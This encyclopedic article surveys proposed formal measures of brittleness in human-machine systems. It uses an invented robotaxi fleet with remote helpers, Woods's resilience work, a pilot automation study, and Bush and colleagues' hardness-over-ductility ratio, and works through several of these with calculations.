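# Formal measures of brittleness in complex human-machine systems

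## What brittleness means in systems of people and machines

Brittleness is the tendency of a system's performance to collapse abruptly when conditions reach or exceed the limits of what it can handle. The word originally described materials such as glass and cast iron, which show almost no visible change under a growing load and then snap. Safety researchers now apply it to hospitals, power grids, space programs and fleets of automated vehicles, where people and machines work together. A formal measure would express how abruptly such a system will fail as a number calculated from a model or from observed performance. Researchers in several fields have proposed measures, but none is generally accepted.

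### A fleet of cars and its helpers

Suppose a company runs 600 self-driving cars in one city. When a car's software cannot settle on a safe action, for instance at a blocked lane, the car stops and sends a request to a remote human helper, who looks through the cameras and picks an option. Ten helpers are on duty, and each request takes one of them a minute, so together they can answer ten requests a minute. In ordinary traffic, a car drives for about two hours between requests, so the fleet sends about five a minute, and passengers hardly notice the pauses.

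Then a power cut darkens the traffic signals in part of the city, and the cars there start to send a request after every ten minutes of driving. Let *s* be the number of cars among the dark signals and *T* the minutes between a request and its answer. An affected car sends one request every 10 + *T* minutes, and any other car one every 120 + *T* minutes. Once all ten helpers are working without a break, they answer ten requests a minute between them, so the waiting time settles where

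$$\frac{s}{10+T}+\frac{600-s}{120+T}=10$$

Setting *T* to one minute, the shortest time possible, gives an *s* of about 61. With fewer affected cars than that, the helpers mostly keep up. With 100, the wait is six and a half minutes. With 200, it is about eighteen minutes, and about 180 cars are standing in the road at any moment, even though no car has broken down and no helper has made a mistake.

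The cars and the helpers form a *joint system*, meaning people and machines treated as one unit whose combined performance an observer measures. The *stress* on the system is the demand or disturbance placed on it, measured on a stated scale, here the number of cars among dark signals. The *boundary* is the region of stress in which the normal way of working stops being adequate, here somewhere around 60 cars. A *performance curve* plots performance against stress. If the company tracks the share of requests answered within three minutes, the curve stays high up to about 50 cars and is close to zero by 100.

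Something like this happened in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when an outage cut power to nearly a third of the city. According to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its robotaxis could already treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in a concentrated spike and a backlog formed. In some cases the delayed responses added to congestion on already jammed streets. Waymo had set up the confirmation checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

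The company's account contains no figures for requests, helpers or waiting times, so an outsider cannot plot the curve. The backlog may not be the whole explanation. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, which the cars need to reach their helpers. A commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School described robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam can require moving cars in a particular order, which is difficult for an operator that treats every car as independent.

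### Woods's definition

David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, has written about brittleness since the 1980s. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016), he describes it as "a rapid fall off or collapse of performance" once events push a system past the limits of what it can handle. These limits form a transition zone that can be sharp or blurred and can move, and the people who run the system easily become overconfident about where it lies.

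Every system has a boundary because its resources are finite. How brittle it is depends on how it behaves as it crosses that boundary. Suppose a second company also has 600 cars and ten helpers, but its cars creep through dark signals without a confirmation whenever the queue for a helper exceeds two minutes. Its helpers also fall behind at about 60 affected cars. Past that point, trips take longer and longer as the outage spreads, but the streets stay open. This fleet is far less brittle than the first, even though both have the same boundary.

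Woods calls the opposite of brittleness graceful extensibility, a system's ability to extend its capacity to adapt when surprising events challenge its boundary. His examples include emergency rooms that change how they work after a mass casualty event. The second company's fallback rule resembles this in a limited way, since its designers had to think of dark signals beforehand.

The definition is verbal, so an engineer still has to decide a good deal, such as how steep a fall must be to count as rapid. Woods also offers a more operational definition based on saturation, the state in which current demands have used up a system's capacity to respond.

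### Reliability, robustness and recovery

Engineers have long had numbers for several neighboring properties, and it is tempting to let one of them stand in for brittleness.

Reliability is the probability of working as required for a stated time under stated conditions. A fleet with poor batteries, in which two cars in a hundred break down on an average day whatever the traffic or weather, is unreliable. But more stress does not make it worse, so its performance curve is low and level. The fleet with ten helpers, by contrast, might answer 99.9 percent of requests promptly for three years simply because the city had no large power cut in that time.

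Robustness is how little a stated property changes under a stated set of disturbances. A fleet that loses 5 percent of its trips for every extra millimeter of rain per hour has low robustness to rain, but it is not brittle, because its decline is steady and a dispatcher can predict it and plan around it. A highly robust system can still be brittle, because its robustness covers only the stated disturbances. In *Resilience is a Verb* (2018), Woods cites work by Jean Carlson and John Doyle on systems that withstand the disturbances their designers planned for but remain fragile to unexpected ones.

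How quickly a system recovers is separate from how abruptly it fails. Suppose a flood is forecast, and a company brings its cars in area by area as the water rises, then needs four days to inspect them and put them back on the road. Its service declines in an orderly way but recovers slowly. The ten-helper fleet can seize up in minutes and be back to normal soon after the power returns. Infrastructure researchers often plot performance against time, from just before a disruption until the system has recovered, and they call this plot a performance curve too. It shows the speed of recovery directly, but a plot of one event cannot show how performance would have changed had the event been slightly larger or smaller.

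The word resilience adds to the confusion because different authors use it for different items on this list. Woods (2015) sorted its technical uses into four groups: resilience as rebound after a shock, as robustness, as the opposite of brittleness, and as the ability to keep adapting over the long run. Mentges, Halekotte and colleagues (2023), in *A resilience glossary shaped by context*, compiled 91 definitions of terms from research on critical infrastructure, with separate entries for reliability, robustness, fragility and brittleness. They define a fragile system as one that loses significant performance when stress passes some threshold, and brittleness as a kind of fragility in which the system collapses suddenly and does not adapt.

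### Where the word came from

Mentges and colleagues credit Woods with coining the term "brittleness". That may be fair for infrastructure research. When they searched a database of scientific articles in 2021 for "resilience" together with "brittle", all but three of the 64 results came from materials science, construction mechanics or ecology. But computer scientists were using the word by the early 1980s to describe expert systems, which are programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as rules.

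In the lecture *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, John McCarthy (1984), one of the founders of artificial intelligence, explained that expert systems were called brittle because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually did not recognize their own limitations. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, used the word for software that meets problems its builders did not foresee. Neither account covers how fast performance falls.

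*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) describes the abrupt fall. It places expert systems on a high plateau of competence and says they "fall off precipitously" at the edge of their knowledge. For example, a program for diagnosing skin disease might conclude that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body had measles. People also fall off the edge of their knowledge, but Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that the human plateau is broader and the descent gentler, because a person can fall back on more general knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit will try textbook electronics, then memories of the same manufacturer's other products, and may finally switch it off and on. This account describes a performance curve in words, with distance from familiar problems as the stress, though nobody had put a scale on that distance.

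Researchers in resilience engineering, which studies how organizations keep working when events surprise them, took up the idea in the 2000s. In an early collection of the field's papers, edited by Erik Hollnagel, Woods and Nancy Leveson and published in 2006, Woods contrasted resilience with brittleness and applied both terms to whole organizations. Woods's examples of brittle collapse include the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 and the Texas energy failure of 2021. Researchers also adopted the analogy with materials, including the practice of plotting a system's response against the load on it.

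### Why the joint system is the unit to measure

In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods proposed treating a person and a program as one system and judging their combined performance, rather than testing the program alone. Designers of expert systems at the time usually built a program that gave mostly correct answers and left a person to catch the wrong ones. Woods argued that the two together can perform better or worse than the program alone. Part of his argument rests on a model of two decision makers in series, in which an automated monitor raises an alarm and a person then checks the evidence and decides. The result depends on how readily the monitor raises alarms and how busy the person is. Even a sensitive monitor loses much of its value as evidence if it is biased toward or against reporting an event.

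People often compensate for a brittle machine. MYCIN, a 1970s expert system that advised physicians on bacterial infections, did as well as specialists when doctors used it as intended. But if a user reported cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. McCarthy observed that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then. A physician would know to treat the diarrhea as well, so a physician using MYCIN was probably not brittle in this case, even though MYCIN alone was.

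Woods sees the same pattern across many industries. In a plenary lecture, *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods called it an empirical finding that systems as designed are more brittle than their stakeholders realize, but fail less often than the design would suggest because people fill the gaps. This makes it hard to infer brittleness from accident records. People fill the gaps so smoothly that managers may not notice the work, and may cut the staff or slack it depends on. Woods also argues that as systems grow larger and more interconnected, average performance can improve while large collapses make up a growing share of failures.

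But useful automation can also weaken the human check on it. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots rerouting problems and one of three planning tools. Ten pilots sketched their own routes, and the computer calculated fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that met limits they set, and the computer automatically proposed a route to the last ten.

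The first problem involved a line of thunderstorms. Nine of the ten pilots in each of the two computer-aided groups chose the computer's route, compared with two of the ten pilots who only sketched. Four of the sketching pilots worked out routes on both sides of the storm, and none of the other twenty pilots did. The sketching pilots had to choose each leg of the route, which led them to zoom in on the map, where they saw how close the storm would be and considered that the forecast might be wrong.

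The computer's route was reasonable in that case, and in the second problem the computer clearly helped. Four of the ten sketching pilots flew south into headwinds, which used about 3 percent more fuel and took eight minutes longer, while 19 of the 20 pilots with computer support took the better northern route. But the software treated every forecast as certain, and Layton and colleagues built a third problem in which this flaw led it to suggest a poor route between two severe storm cells. A pilot who has stopped questioning forecasts is poorly prepared to reject such a suggestion. In *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) drew on the same 30 pilots and 27 airline dispatchers. They noted that designers usually keep a person "in the loop" to catch a brittle tool's errors, but found that an early recommendation from the computer can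 change how that person assesses the situation. The experiments used only a few scenarios and no graded scale of stress, so they cannot yield a performance curve or show how much more brittle the pilots became.

The invented fleet can illustrate the size of such an effect. Suppose the engineers improve the software so that a car drives four hours between requests in ordinary traffic, and the company responds by halving the number of helpers to five. Dark signals still trigger a request after every ten minutes of driving. The boundary drops from about 61 affected cars to about 29, and the wait with 100 affected cars rises from six and a half minutes to 22. On an ordinary day, the new arrangement is at least as good in every way the company is likely to check: the helpers are no busier, passengers sit through half as many pauses, and the wage bill is smaller.

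## What a measure of brittleness must specify

When the company halved its helpers, its fleet became more brittle but none of its everyday figures got worse. The managers would have needed a different measure to detect the change. Before calculating one, analysts must decide whose performance to count, on what scale, under which stresses and over what period. Analysts who make different choices can reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

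### Naming the system, the property and the disturbances

In *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, Alderson and Doyle (2010) say that a claim of robustness must specify the system, the property that stays the same, the set of disturbances, and how to measure whether the property has changed. A claim of fragility must specify the same four things.

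The Ariane 5 rocket carried a backup flight computer. Shortly after launch on its first flight, a software error crashed the backup and, moments later, the primary computer, and the rocket was lost. Its guidance system was robust to the breakdown of one computer but fragile to an error in the program that both ran.

Schwarze, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Structural robustness and vulnerability of networks*, used the rule to resolve apparent contradictions in the literature. One group of ecologists had found that denser connections make a food web more robust to the loss of species, while another had found the opposite for networks of species that benefit one another. Both can be right because they studied different systems. Similarly, a question such as "Are bacteria robust?" can be answered only after specifying the species, its surroundings, a property such as growth, and the changes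 in temperature or nutrients to consider.

For the fleet, the system could be the cars' software, the cars together with their helpers, or all the traffic in the city. Pruchnicki, Key and Rao (2019), in *Problem Solving/Decision Making and Procedures for Unexpected Events*, make the same point about aviation, where an analyst might study one flight crew or the entire national airspace. The choice determines whether the measure includes people. Cutting the helpers from ten to five lowers the boundary by more than half if the system is the cars and helpers together, but changes nothing if it is the software alone. Alderson and Doyle mostly leave human and policy issues aside, although they grant that these can dominate the technology, so an analyst who uses their rule has to add people to the system's definition.

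The choice of property can create or remove a cliff. The share of requests that the ten helpers answer within three minutes collapses between 50 and 100 affected cars, but once the helpers fall behind, the average wait climbs almost in a straight line, by roughly six minutes for every 50 extra cars. The abruptness comes largely from the three-minute limit. The cliff is real if a car that stands still for more than three minutes blocks an intersection, but the company can learn very little from it if someone chose the limit to make a contract more attractive.

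A claim of robustness needs only a set of disturbances, but a claim of brittleness also needs them ordered from mild to severe, with some notion of the distance between them, because abruptness makes no sense otherwise. Strigini (2012) argues in *Fault tolerance and resilience* that no single indicator captures how stressful an environment is. A computer system that is available 99 percent of the time under a standard test load may do worse in a setting that looks milder, because the mix of disturbances is different. Grading conditions by how badly the system performs in them makes every performance curve slope downward by construction. Any severity scale also omits stresses that nobody foresaw.

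### Why averages fail

Suppose evaluators score two designs from 0 to 100. Design A scores 98 in routine cases and 20 in hard ones, while design B scores 92 and 74. If 10 percent of the cases are hard, the averages are identical:

$$0.9\times 98+0.1\times 20 \;=\; 0.9\times 92+0.1\times 74 \;=\; 90.2$$

If a share *h* of the cases is hard, A averages 98 − 78*h* and B averages 92 − 18*h*. With 30 percent hard cases, B leads by 86.6 to 74.6. With 5 percent, A leads by 94.1 to 91.1, so a company that ran its trials in a month with few hard cases would buy A.

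According to Strigini, a record of how well a system worked despite disturbances is useful for settling a contract dispute, and it predicts future performance reasonably well as long as the environment stays the same. It does not predict performance under a different mix of disturbances, which can even reverse the ranking of two systems.

Reporting the two scores separately would show that A's drop of 78 points is worse than B's 18. But two categories cannot show whether a decline is abrupt, because A might decline steadily through the cases in between. The evaluators need to test several levels of stress and then choose how to summarize the results. Schwarze and colleagues review several summaries that network scientists use. The table applies them to two more invented designs, each scoring 100 without stress.

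| | Design C | Design D |
|---|---|---|
| Score at stress levels 1 to 5 | 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 | 100, 100, 100, 50, 0 |
| Average score | 70 | 70 |
| Largest loss | 50 | 100 |
| Mildest stress that costs at least 20 points | level 2 | level 4 |
| Chance of scoring at least 75, if all levels are equally likely | 40% | 60% |

Design D holds steady and then collapses, yet it ties with design C on the average and scores better on two of the other summaries. The two designs would also tie on the R index, a popular measure that averages performance, relative to the undamaged state, over progressively heavier damage. D scores worse only on the largest loss, and a design that lost 20 points at every level until it reached zero would score just as badly. The biggest drop between neighboring levels, 10 points for C and 50 for D, does reveal D's collapse, but it depends on how closely the evaluators happened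 to space their levels.

Real tests also produce near-ties of this kind. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) reports on ten AI agent systems that carried out household tasks in a simulator. Two of them, Reflexion and CoPAL, had almost the same success rate, 56.3 and 55.8 percent, but their recovery costs differed by a factor of 4.8. Recovery cost is the extra planning, movement and time an agent needs to recover from a disturbance. A buyer who saw only the success rates would have missed this difference. The tests involved no people, however, and recovery cost does not measure abruptness.

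### Why slope alone fails

The obvious remedy is to measure how steeply performance falls as stress rises. For example, a low-limit design's performance might drop from 100 to 0 as stress rises from 10 to 20, while a high-limit design's makes the same drop as stress rises from 100 to 120. On a linear scale, the low-limit design loses 10 points per unit of stress and the high-limit design loses 5, so the low-limit design looks twice as brittle.

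Plotting the same results on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the stress by a fixed factor, changes the comparison. Going from 10 to 20 is one doubling, while going from 100 to 120 is only about a quarter of a doubling (log₂ 1.2 ≈ 0.263). The low-limit design therefore loses 100 points per doubling and the high-limit design about 380, so the high-limit design now looks almost four times as brittle. If the evaluators know only the order of the stress levels, they can stretch or squeeze the scale to make either fall look as gentle or as steep as they like.

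Dividing the width of each fall by the stress at which it starts gives a number without units, 1.0 for the low-limit design and 0.2 for the high-limit one. This makes it possible to compare a fleet, whose stress is measured in cars, with a hospital, whose stress is measured in patients. But like a logarithmic scale, the division gives an extra unit of stress less weight when the limit is high. It also works only if zero on the scale means no stress, which is false for a scale like degrees Celsius.

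It is better to choose based on how stress grows in practice. If stress rises by one unit a minute, the low-limit design takes ten minutes to go from full performance to none, and the high-limit design takes twenty. If stress doubles every ten minutes, the low-limit design still takes ten minutes, but the high-limit design takes only 2.6. For the people running the system, abruptness means in practice how long they have between the first visible decline and the collapse.

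### Hoffman and Hancock's proposal

Time also has the advantage that every field measures it in the same units. In *Measuring Resilience* (2017), the human factors researchers Hoffman and Hancock propose a way to compare resilience across systems and domains. They use "resilience" to mean a system's capacity to change when circumstances push it beyond the limits of its competence, which is close to Woods's graceful extensibility. As Pruchnicki and colleagues summarize the proposal, an observer would record how long a work system takes to recognize and characterize an anomaly, to specify new goals, and to identify and muster new resources.

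The fleet's control room staff might need four minutes to work out that dark signals are causing the backlog, two more to decide that keeping intersections clear matters more than finishing trips, and fifteen to call in extra helpers. A 21-minute response is fast enough if the collapse takes an hour, but too slow to help the high-limit design when stress doubles every ten minutes. Response times therefore indicate brittleness only when compared with an estimate of the time available.

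A measure based only on response time would give a fast but bad response a good score. Pruchnicki and colleagues describe an accident in LaGrange, Georgia, in which a pilot was surprised to see a glider and its tow plane on an intersecting runway and reacted with excessive control inputs. The pilot's aircraft stalled and crashed, killing everyone on board. The other two pilots reported that the maneuver had not been necessary.

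*Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, by Grimm, Gorman and colleagues, reports two experiments that tested the idea that speed matters, using teams that flew a simulated drone. A trained experimenter played the pilot, which the navigator and photographer believed was software. The researchers introduced failures and timed how long each team took to reorganize its messages, its controls and the drone's movements. These times correlated consistently with how efficiently teams photographed their targets and with how that efficiency changed after a failure, but less consistently with the overall mission score. This is decent evidence that timing captures something about how teams respond, but timing does not locate a team's boundary or show how abruptly the team would fail beyond it.

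Grimm and colleagues also point out a problem with their own recovery score, which subtracts a team's efficiency on the target hit by the failure from its efficiency on the next target. On their scale of 0 to 1,000, a team that falls to 300 and returns to 900 would score 600, while a team that stays at 900 and a team that stays at 200 would both score zero.

### Duration and recovery

One way to avoid this trap is to compare people with their own earlier performance. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, does so in a stress test for people whose AI adviser becomes unreliable. Let *p*(*t*) be a person's performance at time *t*, divided by that person's performance before the trouble began. The deepest loss *D* and the average loss *L* over an observation period of length *T* are

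$$D=\max\left(0,\;1-\min_t p(t)\right),\qquad L=\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \max\left(0,\;1-p(t)\right)dt$$

Suppose two people both drop to 40 percent of their earlier performance. One recovers fully after a tenth of the observation period, and the other never recovers. *D* is 0.6 for both, but *L* is 0.06 for the person who recovers and 0.6 for the other. Liu insists that a score means nothing without the function it protects, the baseline, the challenge and the observation period, and also asks researchers to report the measures they collected to explain the response. Dividing by earlier performance becomes unstable when that performance was very poor. Both numbers describe the response to one challenge, so a researcher would have to repeat the test with progressively worse advice to see whether performance falls abruptly.

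A measure of brittleness must specify how long the stress lasts as well as its size. With 200 cars affected, the wait reaches eighteen minutes only if the outage lasts long enough for the queue to build up. A request made five minutes after the signals go dark would wait only six or seven minutes. Strigini raises the same objection to borrowing the stress-strain diagram from materials science. The diagram suits a load that increases slowly, with the material settling at each step, whereas organizations often face sudden or repeated shocks. Evaluators who speed up a test by squeezing a year's worth of disturbances into a day tire out the staff and overwhelm slow repair processes that would have coped in normal use.

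Even the schedule of observations can affect how brittle a system appears. In an example from Schwarze and colleagues, an analyst checks a power grid every morning at eight and almost never finds a blackout. The grid might be very robust, or it might lose power for a few seconds many times a day and recover each time.

Whether such brief failures should count depends on their consequences. Strigini imagines two computers exposed to strong electromagnetic noise. One is heavily shielded and rarely fails, while the other fails often but always recovers in time to keep the service going. The second computer's ability to recover is not in itself a reason to prefer it, but it is valuable if it also helps against disturbances that shielding cannot stop. A measure of brittleness must therefore specify how long and how deep a loss must be to count as a collapse, since a few seconds without service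 may be trivial for a website but fatal for an aircraft close to the ground.

### Tests for a candidate measure

These difficulties suggest four tests. First, a good measure should give the distance to the boundary separately from the abruptness of the fall. At a stress of 50, the high-limit design works perfectly and the low-limit design has already failed, regardless of which has the steeper slope. The remedies also differ, since a system close to its boundary needs more capacity or less load, while one whose performance falls suddenly needs earlier warning or a fallback.

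Many established measures give only the distance to the boundary. Strigini's examples include the angle from which a ship can right itself and the number of failed components a computer can withstand. Engineers can often work out such limits from a design, and the limits usually hold in new environments. But they don't measure how performance declines before the limit or what happens beyond it. Woods has long distinguished closeness to the boundary, called "margin", from behavior near it, called "tolerance". Strigini found margin hard to determine for organizations, and noted that graceful degradation, a common requirement in computing, had no standard measure.

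A change of units, such as from minutes to hours, should also not alter which of two systems the measure ranks as more brittle. No formula can preserve the ranking under every possible rescaling, as the low-limit and high-limit designs show, so the measure's definition should state the scale and give a reason for choosing it.

A measure of brittleness should reflect what people contribute. Fault-tolerance engineers often use a coverage factor *c*, the probability that a system handles a disturbance successfully once it has occurred. If disturbances are rare and arrive with frequency *f*, the system fails with frequency (1 − *c*)*f*. For example, a system with 50 disturbances a year and a *c* of 0.98 fails once a year. Strigini finds the coverage factor attractive because engineers can estimate *c* in a laboratory and combine it with the *f* they expect in the field. He warns, however, that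 *c* depends on the type of disturbance.

When people share the work, *c* can also depend on *f*. The ten helpers answer promptly only while requests stay within their capacity. An engineer who measured *c* on a quiet day and treated it as fixed would predict that failures grow in proportion to requests, and would miss the collapse. To measure the helpers' contribution, the engineer would have to test cars and helpers together at several workloads, and again with fewer helpers.

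Lastly, analysts must be able to estimate the measure before a disaster. Past performance is a weak guide, because an organization that looks unchanged may have lost experienced staff or grown less alert during a long quiet spell. Some safety researchers look instead for leading indicators, such as management commitment or preparedness. Strigini mentions a large study of ship operations that set out to compare anonymous surveys of safety culture with records of accidents and near misses. A strong correlation could give early warning that accidents on a ship were becoming too likely, but it would not show how much stress the crew could handle. Strigini also doubts that anyone could build predictive design models from such indicators.

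A system's limit is hard to estimate early if the estimate must account for what people contribute. An engineer can calculate from a ship's drawings how far it can tilt and still right itself, but not how well the crew will cope when the cargo shifts in a storm.

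## Measures based on the shape of the performance curve

A laboratory tests how brittle a metal is by clamping a bar at both ends, pulling it with increasing force and recording how far it stretches. Stress is the force per unit of cross-sectional area, and strain is the stretch per unit of length. Up to a limit called the yield stress, the bar returns to its original length when released. Beyond that limit it is permanently stretched, and eventually it breaks. Mild steel stretches much further before breaking than cast iron, which is brittle. Woods uses this behavior as an analogy for brittleness in human-machine systems, and several groups have tried to derive a numerical measure from it.

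### Hardness over ductility

Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh (1999), in *Brittle System Analysis*, proposed a formula. Bush was a computer scientist at General Electric, and most of the paper's examples come from communications networks. It starts by giving each term from materials science a counterpart:

| Materials science | Systems |
|---|---|
| Stress | Amount by which a parameter exceeds its tolerance |
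| Hardness | Level of performance within tolerance |
| Ductility | Level of performance outside tolerance |
| Toughness | Robustness |
| Reversible strain | Degradation from which the system can recover |
| Plastic strain | Degradation from which it cannot recover |
| Brittle fracture | Sudden, steep decline in performance |

Tolerance is the range of conditions in the system's specification. A router with a specified limit of 1,000 packets a second is under no stress at 900 and under a stress of 200 at 1,200. The analogy is loose in places. Later in the paper, plastic strain corresponds to adaptation, which is nearly the opposite of permanent damage.

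Let *H* be the area under the performance curve within tolerance and *D* the area under it outside tolerance. Brittleness is then

$$B=\frac{H}{D}$$

Suppose designs E and F both have a tolerance limit of 10 units. Design E performs at 100 up to the limit, then falls in a straight line to zero at 12. Design F performs at 80 up to the limit, then falls in a straight line to zero at 30. For E, *H* is 1,000 and *D* is 100, so *B* is 10. For F, *H* and *D* are both 800, so *B* is 1. The ratio fits the intuition that E is more brittle.

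A brittle design can still be the better purchase. Bush and colleagues weight each area by how likely the parameter *x* is to lie inside or outside the tolerated range *T*, and by the value *U* that the user places on performance there:

$$\text{Utility}=P[x\in T]\,H\,U_{\text{normal}}+P[x\notin T]\,D\,U_{\text{outside}}$$

If the user values performance within and outside tolerance equally, design E is better when conditions stay within tolerance more than 78 percent of the time. If performance outside tolerance is worth twice as much, as it might be for an ambulance radio, that threshold rises to 87.5 percent. Bush and colleagues complained that designers usually compared settings only under normal operation, and so chose designs like E by default.

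### How the ratio does on the tests

For any curve that is flat up to its limit and then falls in a straight line to zero, the ratio simplifies. If the limit is at stress *L* and the fall is *w* units wide, then

$$B=\frac{2L}{w}$$

This ratio is twice the inverse of the relative width used earlier to compare a low-limit and a high-limit design. The low-limit design, whose performance falls between 10 and 20, scores 2, and the high-limit design, whose performance falls between 100 and 120, scores 10. If an engineer doubled design E's tolerance to 20 units and left the fall equally steep, its brittleness score would also double. The ratio therefore fails the test of keeping distance to the boundary separate from abruptness, and it penalizes a system for having a distant boundary.

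The measure also does not reliably detect abruptness. Design E declines gradually as stress rises from 10 to 12. A design that performs at 100 until stress reaches 11 and then drops straight to zero has the same area outside tolerance, 100, so it also scores 10. So does a design that loses 90 points as soon as it leaves tolerance and then stays at 10 until stress reaches 20.

The ratio depends less on the choice of units. Converting minutes to hours, or percentages to fractions, multiplies both areas by the same factor and does not change the ratio. However, a logarithmic scale has no zero, so it provides no natural baseline for measuring *H*.

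The measure accounts for people only if they helped to produce the curve, and even then the result depends on who sets the tolerance. If the share of requests that the ten-helper fleet answers within three minutes falls in a straight line from 100 percent at 50 affected cars to zero at 100, the ratio is 2. Halving the number of helpers might squeeze the curve to half its width, so that it falls between 25 and 50 cars. If the company then moves its tolerance limit to 25 cars, the ratio is still 2, although a steadily spreading outage now takes the fleet from full service to none in half the time. If the company leaves the limit at 50, no service remains beyond that limit and the ratio is infinite.

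To estimate *D* before a disaster, engineers need either tests beyond the specified limits or a model they trust there. Bush and colleagues offer a model of a router whose packets wait in a queue with room for *N*. If packets arrive at a fraction *ρ* of the rate at which the router can process them, the probability that the queue has room is

$$P[n<N]=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\rho^n(1-\rho)=1-\rho^N$$

With room for ten packets, this gives 99.9 percent at half load, 89 percent at 80 percent load, 65 percent at 90 percent load and zero at full load. Much of this steep drop comes from the choice of model, because the formula is for a queue that can grow without limit. A real router that discards packets whenever ten are already inside would lose only about one in eleven at full load, because each discard keeps the queue from growing. Any brittleness score calculated from the formula would contain the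 same error.

### Design settings and chains of components

A designer also wants to know which settings make a system more ductile. Bush and colleagues compare the performance curves for two values, *x*₁ and *x*₂, of one design parameter. They take the difference *γ* between two areas that the curves enclose, and define the sensitivity *ψ* as its rate of change:

$$\gamma(x_1,x_2)=A-B,\qquad \psi=\frac{\partial\gamma}{\partial x_1}$$

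(*B* here is an area, not the brittleness ratio.) In their example, the sensitivity shrinks to zero as the two settings converge and grows as they move apart. It therefore depends on the reference setting, so a manufacturer could not list it on a data sheet as a property of one design. In their simpler example of reserve bandwidth, a telephone network that keeps more of its capacity in reserve serves fewer users but cuts off fewer calls in progress when capacity drops.

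They then ask how brittleness spreads through a chain of components, each of which works on the output of the one before. A component with brittleness *b* improves the performance it receives while conditions are within tolerance, and degrades it in proportion to the excess when they are not. If *p* is the probability of being within tolerance and *e* is the average excess when outside it, their equation rearranges to

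$$P_{\text{out}}=P_{\text{in}}\left[1+b\left(p-e(1-p)\right)\right]$$

Here *b* is a coefficient that sets both the bonus and the penalty, rather than a ratio of areas as before. (In another equation, which relates brittleness to tolerance, it is the slope of a straight line.) Brittleness improves performance if *p* − *e*(1 − *p*) is positive and reduces it if negative. The simulation drew conditions from a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a variance of 3, and set the upper limit at 11. Conditions are then within tolerance about 72 percent of the time and otherwise exceed the limit by about 1.08 on average, so the equation multiplies performance by 1 + 0.42*b*. If the standard deviation were 3 instead of the variance, the multiplier would be 1 − 0.13*b*, and brittleness would reduce the same component's performance.

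The simulation had four components. Components 1 and 3 each supplied an input with a performance of one. Component 2, in the middle, had a brittleness that varied from zero to 0.8, and component 4, with a brittleness of 0.3, produced the final output. Component 2 improved as its brittleness rose from 0.2 to 0.5, but the whole system got worse. Bush and colleagues explain that component 4 could do no better than its worst input allowed, and that input came from component 3, so the improvement in component 2 did not help the system.

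A further simulation used two components in a row. One had a brittleness of 0.5, and the other's brittleness varied from zero to one. The varied component was placed first, then second. The system performed best when the more brittle component came second, which Bush and colleagues attribute to its having fewer opportunities to affect other components. Their equation does not predict this, because applying it twice multiplies the input by two factors, and the order of multiplication makes no difference. The effect must come from another feature of the simulation or from chance, so it is weak grounds for a general design rule.

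In the same paper, Bush and colleagues give the opposite advice for data networks, where they say the component that handles a packet early should be less ductile than the later ones. If a transmission is going to fail, it should fail before the network has carried the packet most of the way and has to send it again. Putting the brittle component last is meant to maximize the average quality of the output, while putting it first is meant to save work on jobs that will fail anyway. A robotaxi company faces the same choice when its booking software can either refuse trips into a blackout or accept them despite the risk. Refusing abruptly makes the booking stage look brittle, but it keeps cars from stopping halfway with passengers inside.

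### The stress-strain plot for organizations

Woods and John Wreathall worked out the materials analogy for organizations in a 2008 book chapter. Their plot shows demand on the vertical axis and how far the organization stretches to meet it on the horizontal axis, both relative to a base level. Neither axis shows performance. The post *Fundamental* on Kitchen Soap, a blog about running large websites, quotes the chapter at length.

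In the uniform region, the organization stretches smoothly as demand varies, because its plans, training, staff and equipment already allow for the variation. A website team in this region handles more visitors by adding servers.

The uniform region ends when demand outgrows the organization's plans. Woods and Wreathall call the next region the extra region, or x-region. In this region, gaps start to appear in the organization's ability to work safely and effectively, and people fill them with extra work, borrowed resources and new strategies. The blog gives the example of operations staff who compensate for weaknesses in a website's architecture. Their effort can stay largely invisible and keep growing until they burn out.

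The curve ends at a failure point, where the organization has exhausted its capacity to adapt. Woods and Wreathall describe the decline toward this point by the slope of the curve and the distance to the failure point, and call rapid collapse one kind of brittleness. An organization that notices the decline early enough can restructure and start a new uniform region. For example, a website team might split an overloaded database into several smaller ones so that adding servers works again.

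Nemeth, Wears and colleagues, in *Minding the Gaps*, used this approach to describe a large hospital emergency department whose staff had four strategies. On an ordinary day they adjusted the resources they already had. As demand rose, someone recognized the strain and found additional resources, for example by moving admitted patients into the hallway. Under heavier demand the whole department had to change how it worked and treat only life-threatening illness. The staff reserved a complete reorganization for catastrophes such as mass casualties. These strategies show what stretching consists of, although they do not correspond one to one with the regions of the plot.

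One evening shift began at 3 p.m. with 43 admitted patients waiting in the department for hospital beds. The unit for such patients held 28, and the other 15 were in the acute care areas and the hallway. Patients on ventilators filled all four critical care bays. A critically ill patient arrived by ambulance, and five more came over the next four hours, along with many who were seriously ill. The department ran out of stretchers and put patients in chairs near the nursing station. Staff later called the situation a "free fall" because they no longer knew how many patients they had or what was wrong with them. They regained control at about 10 p.m.

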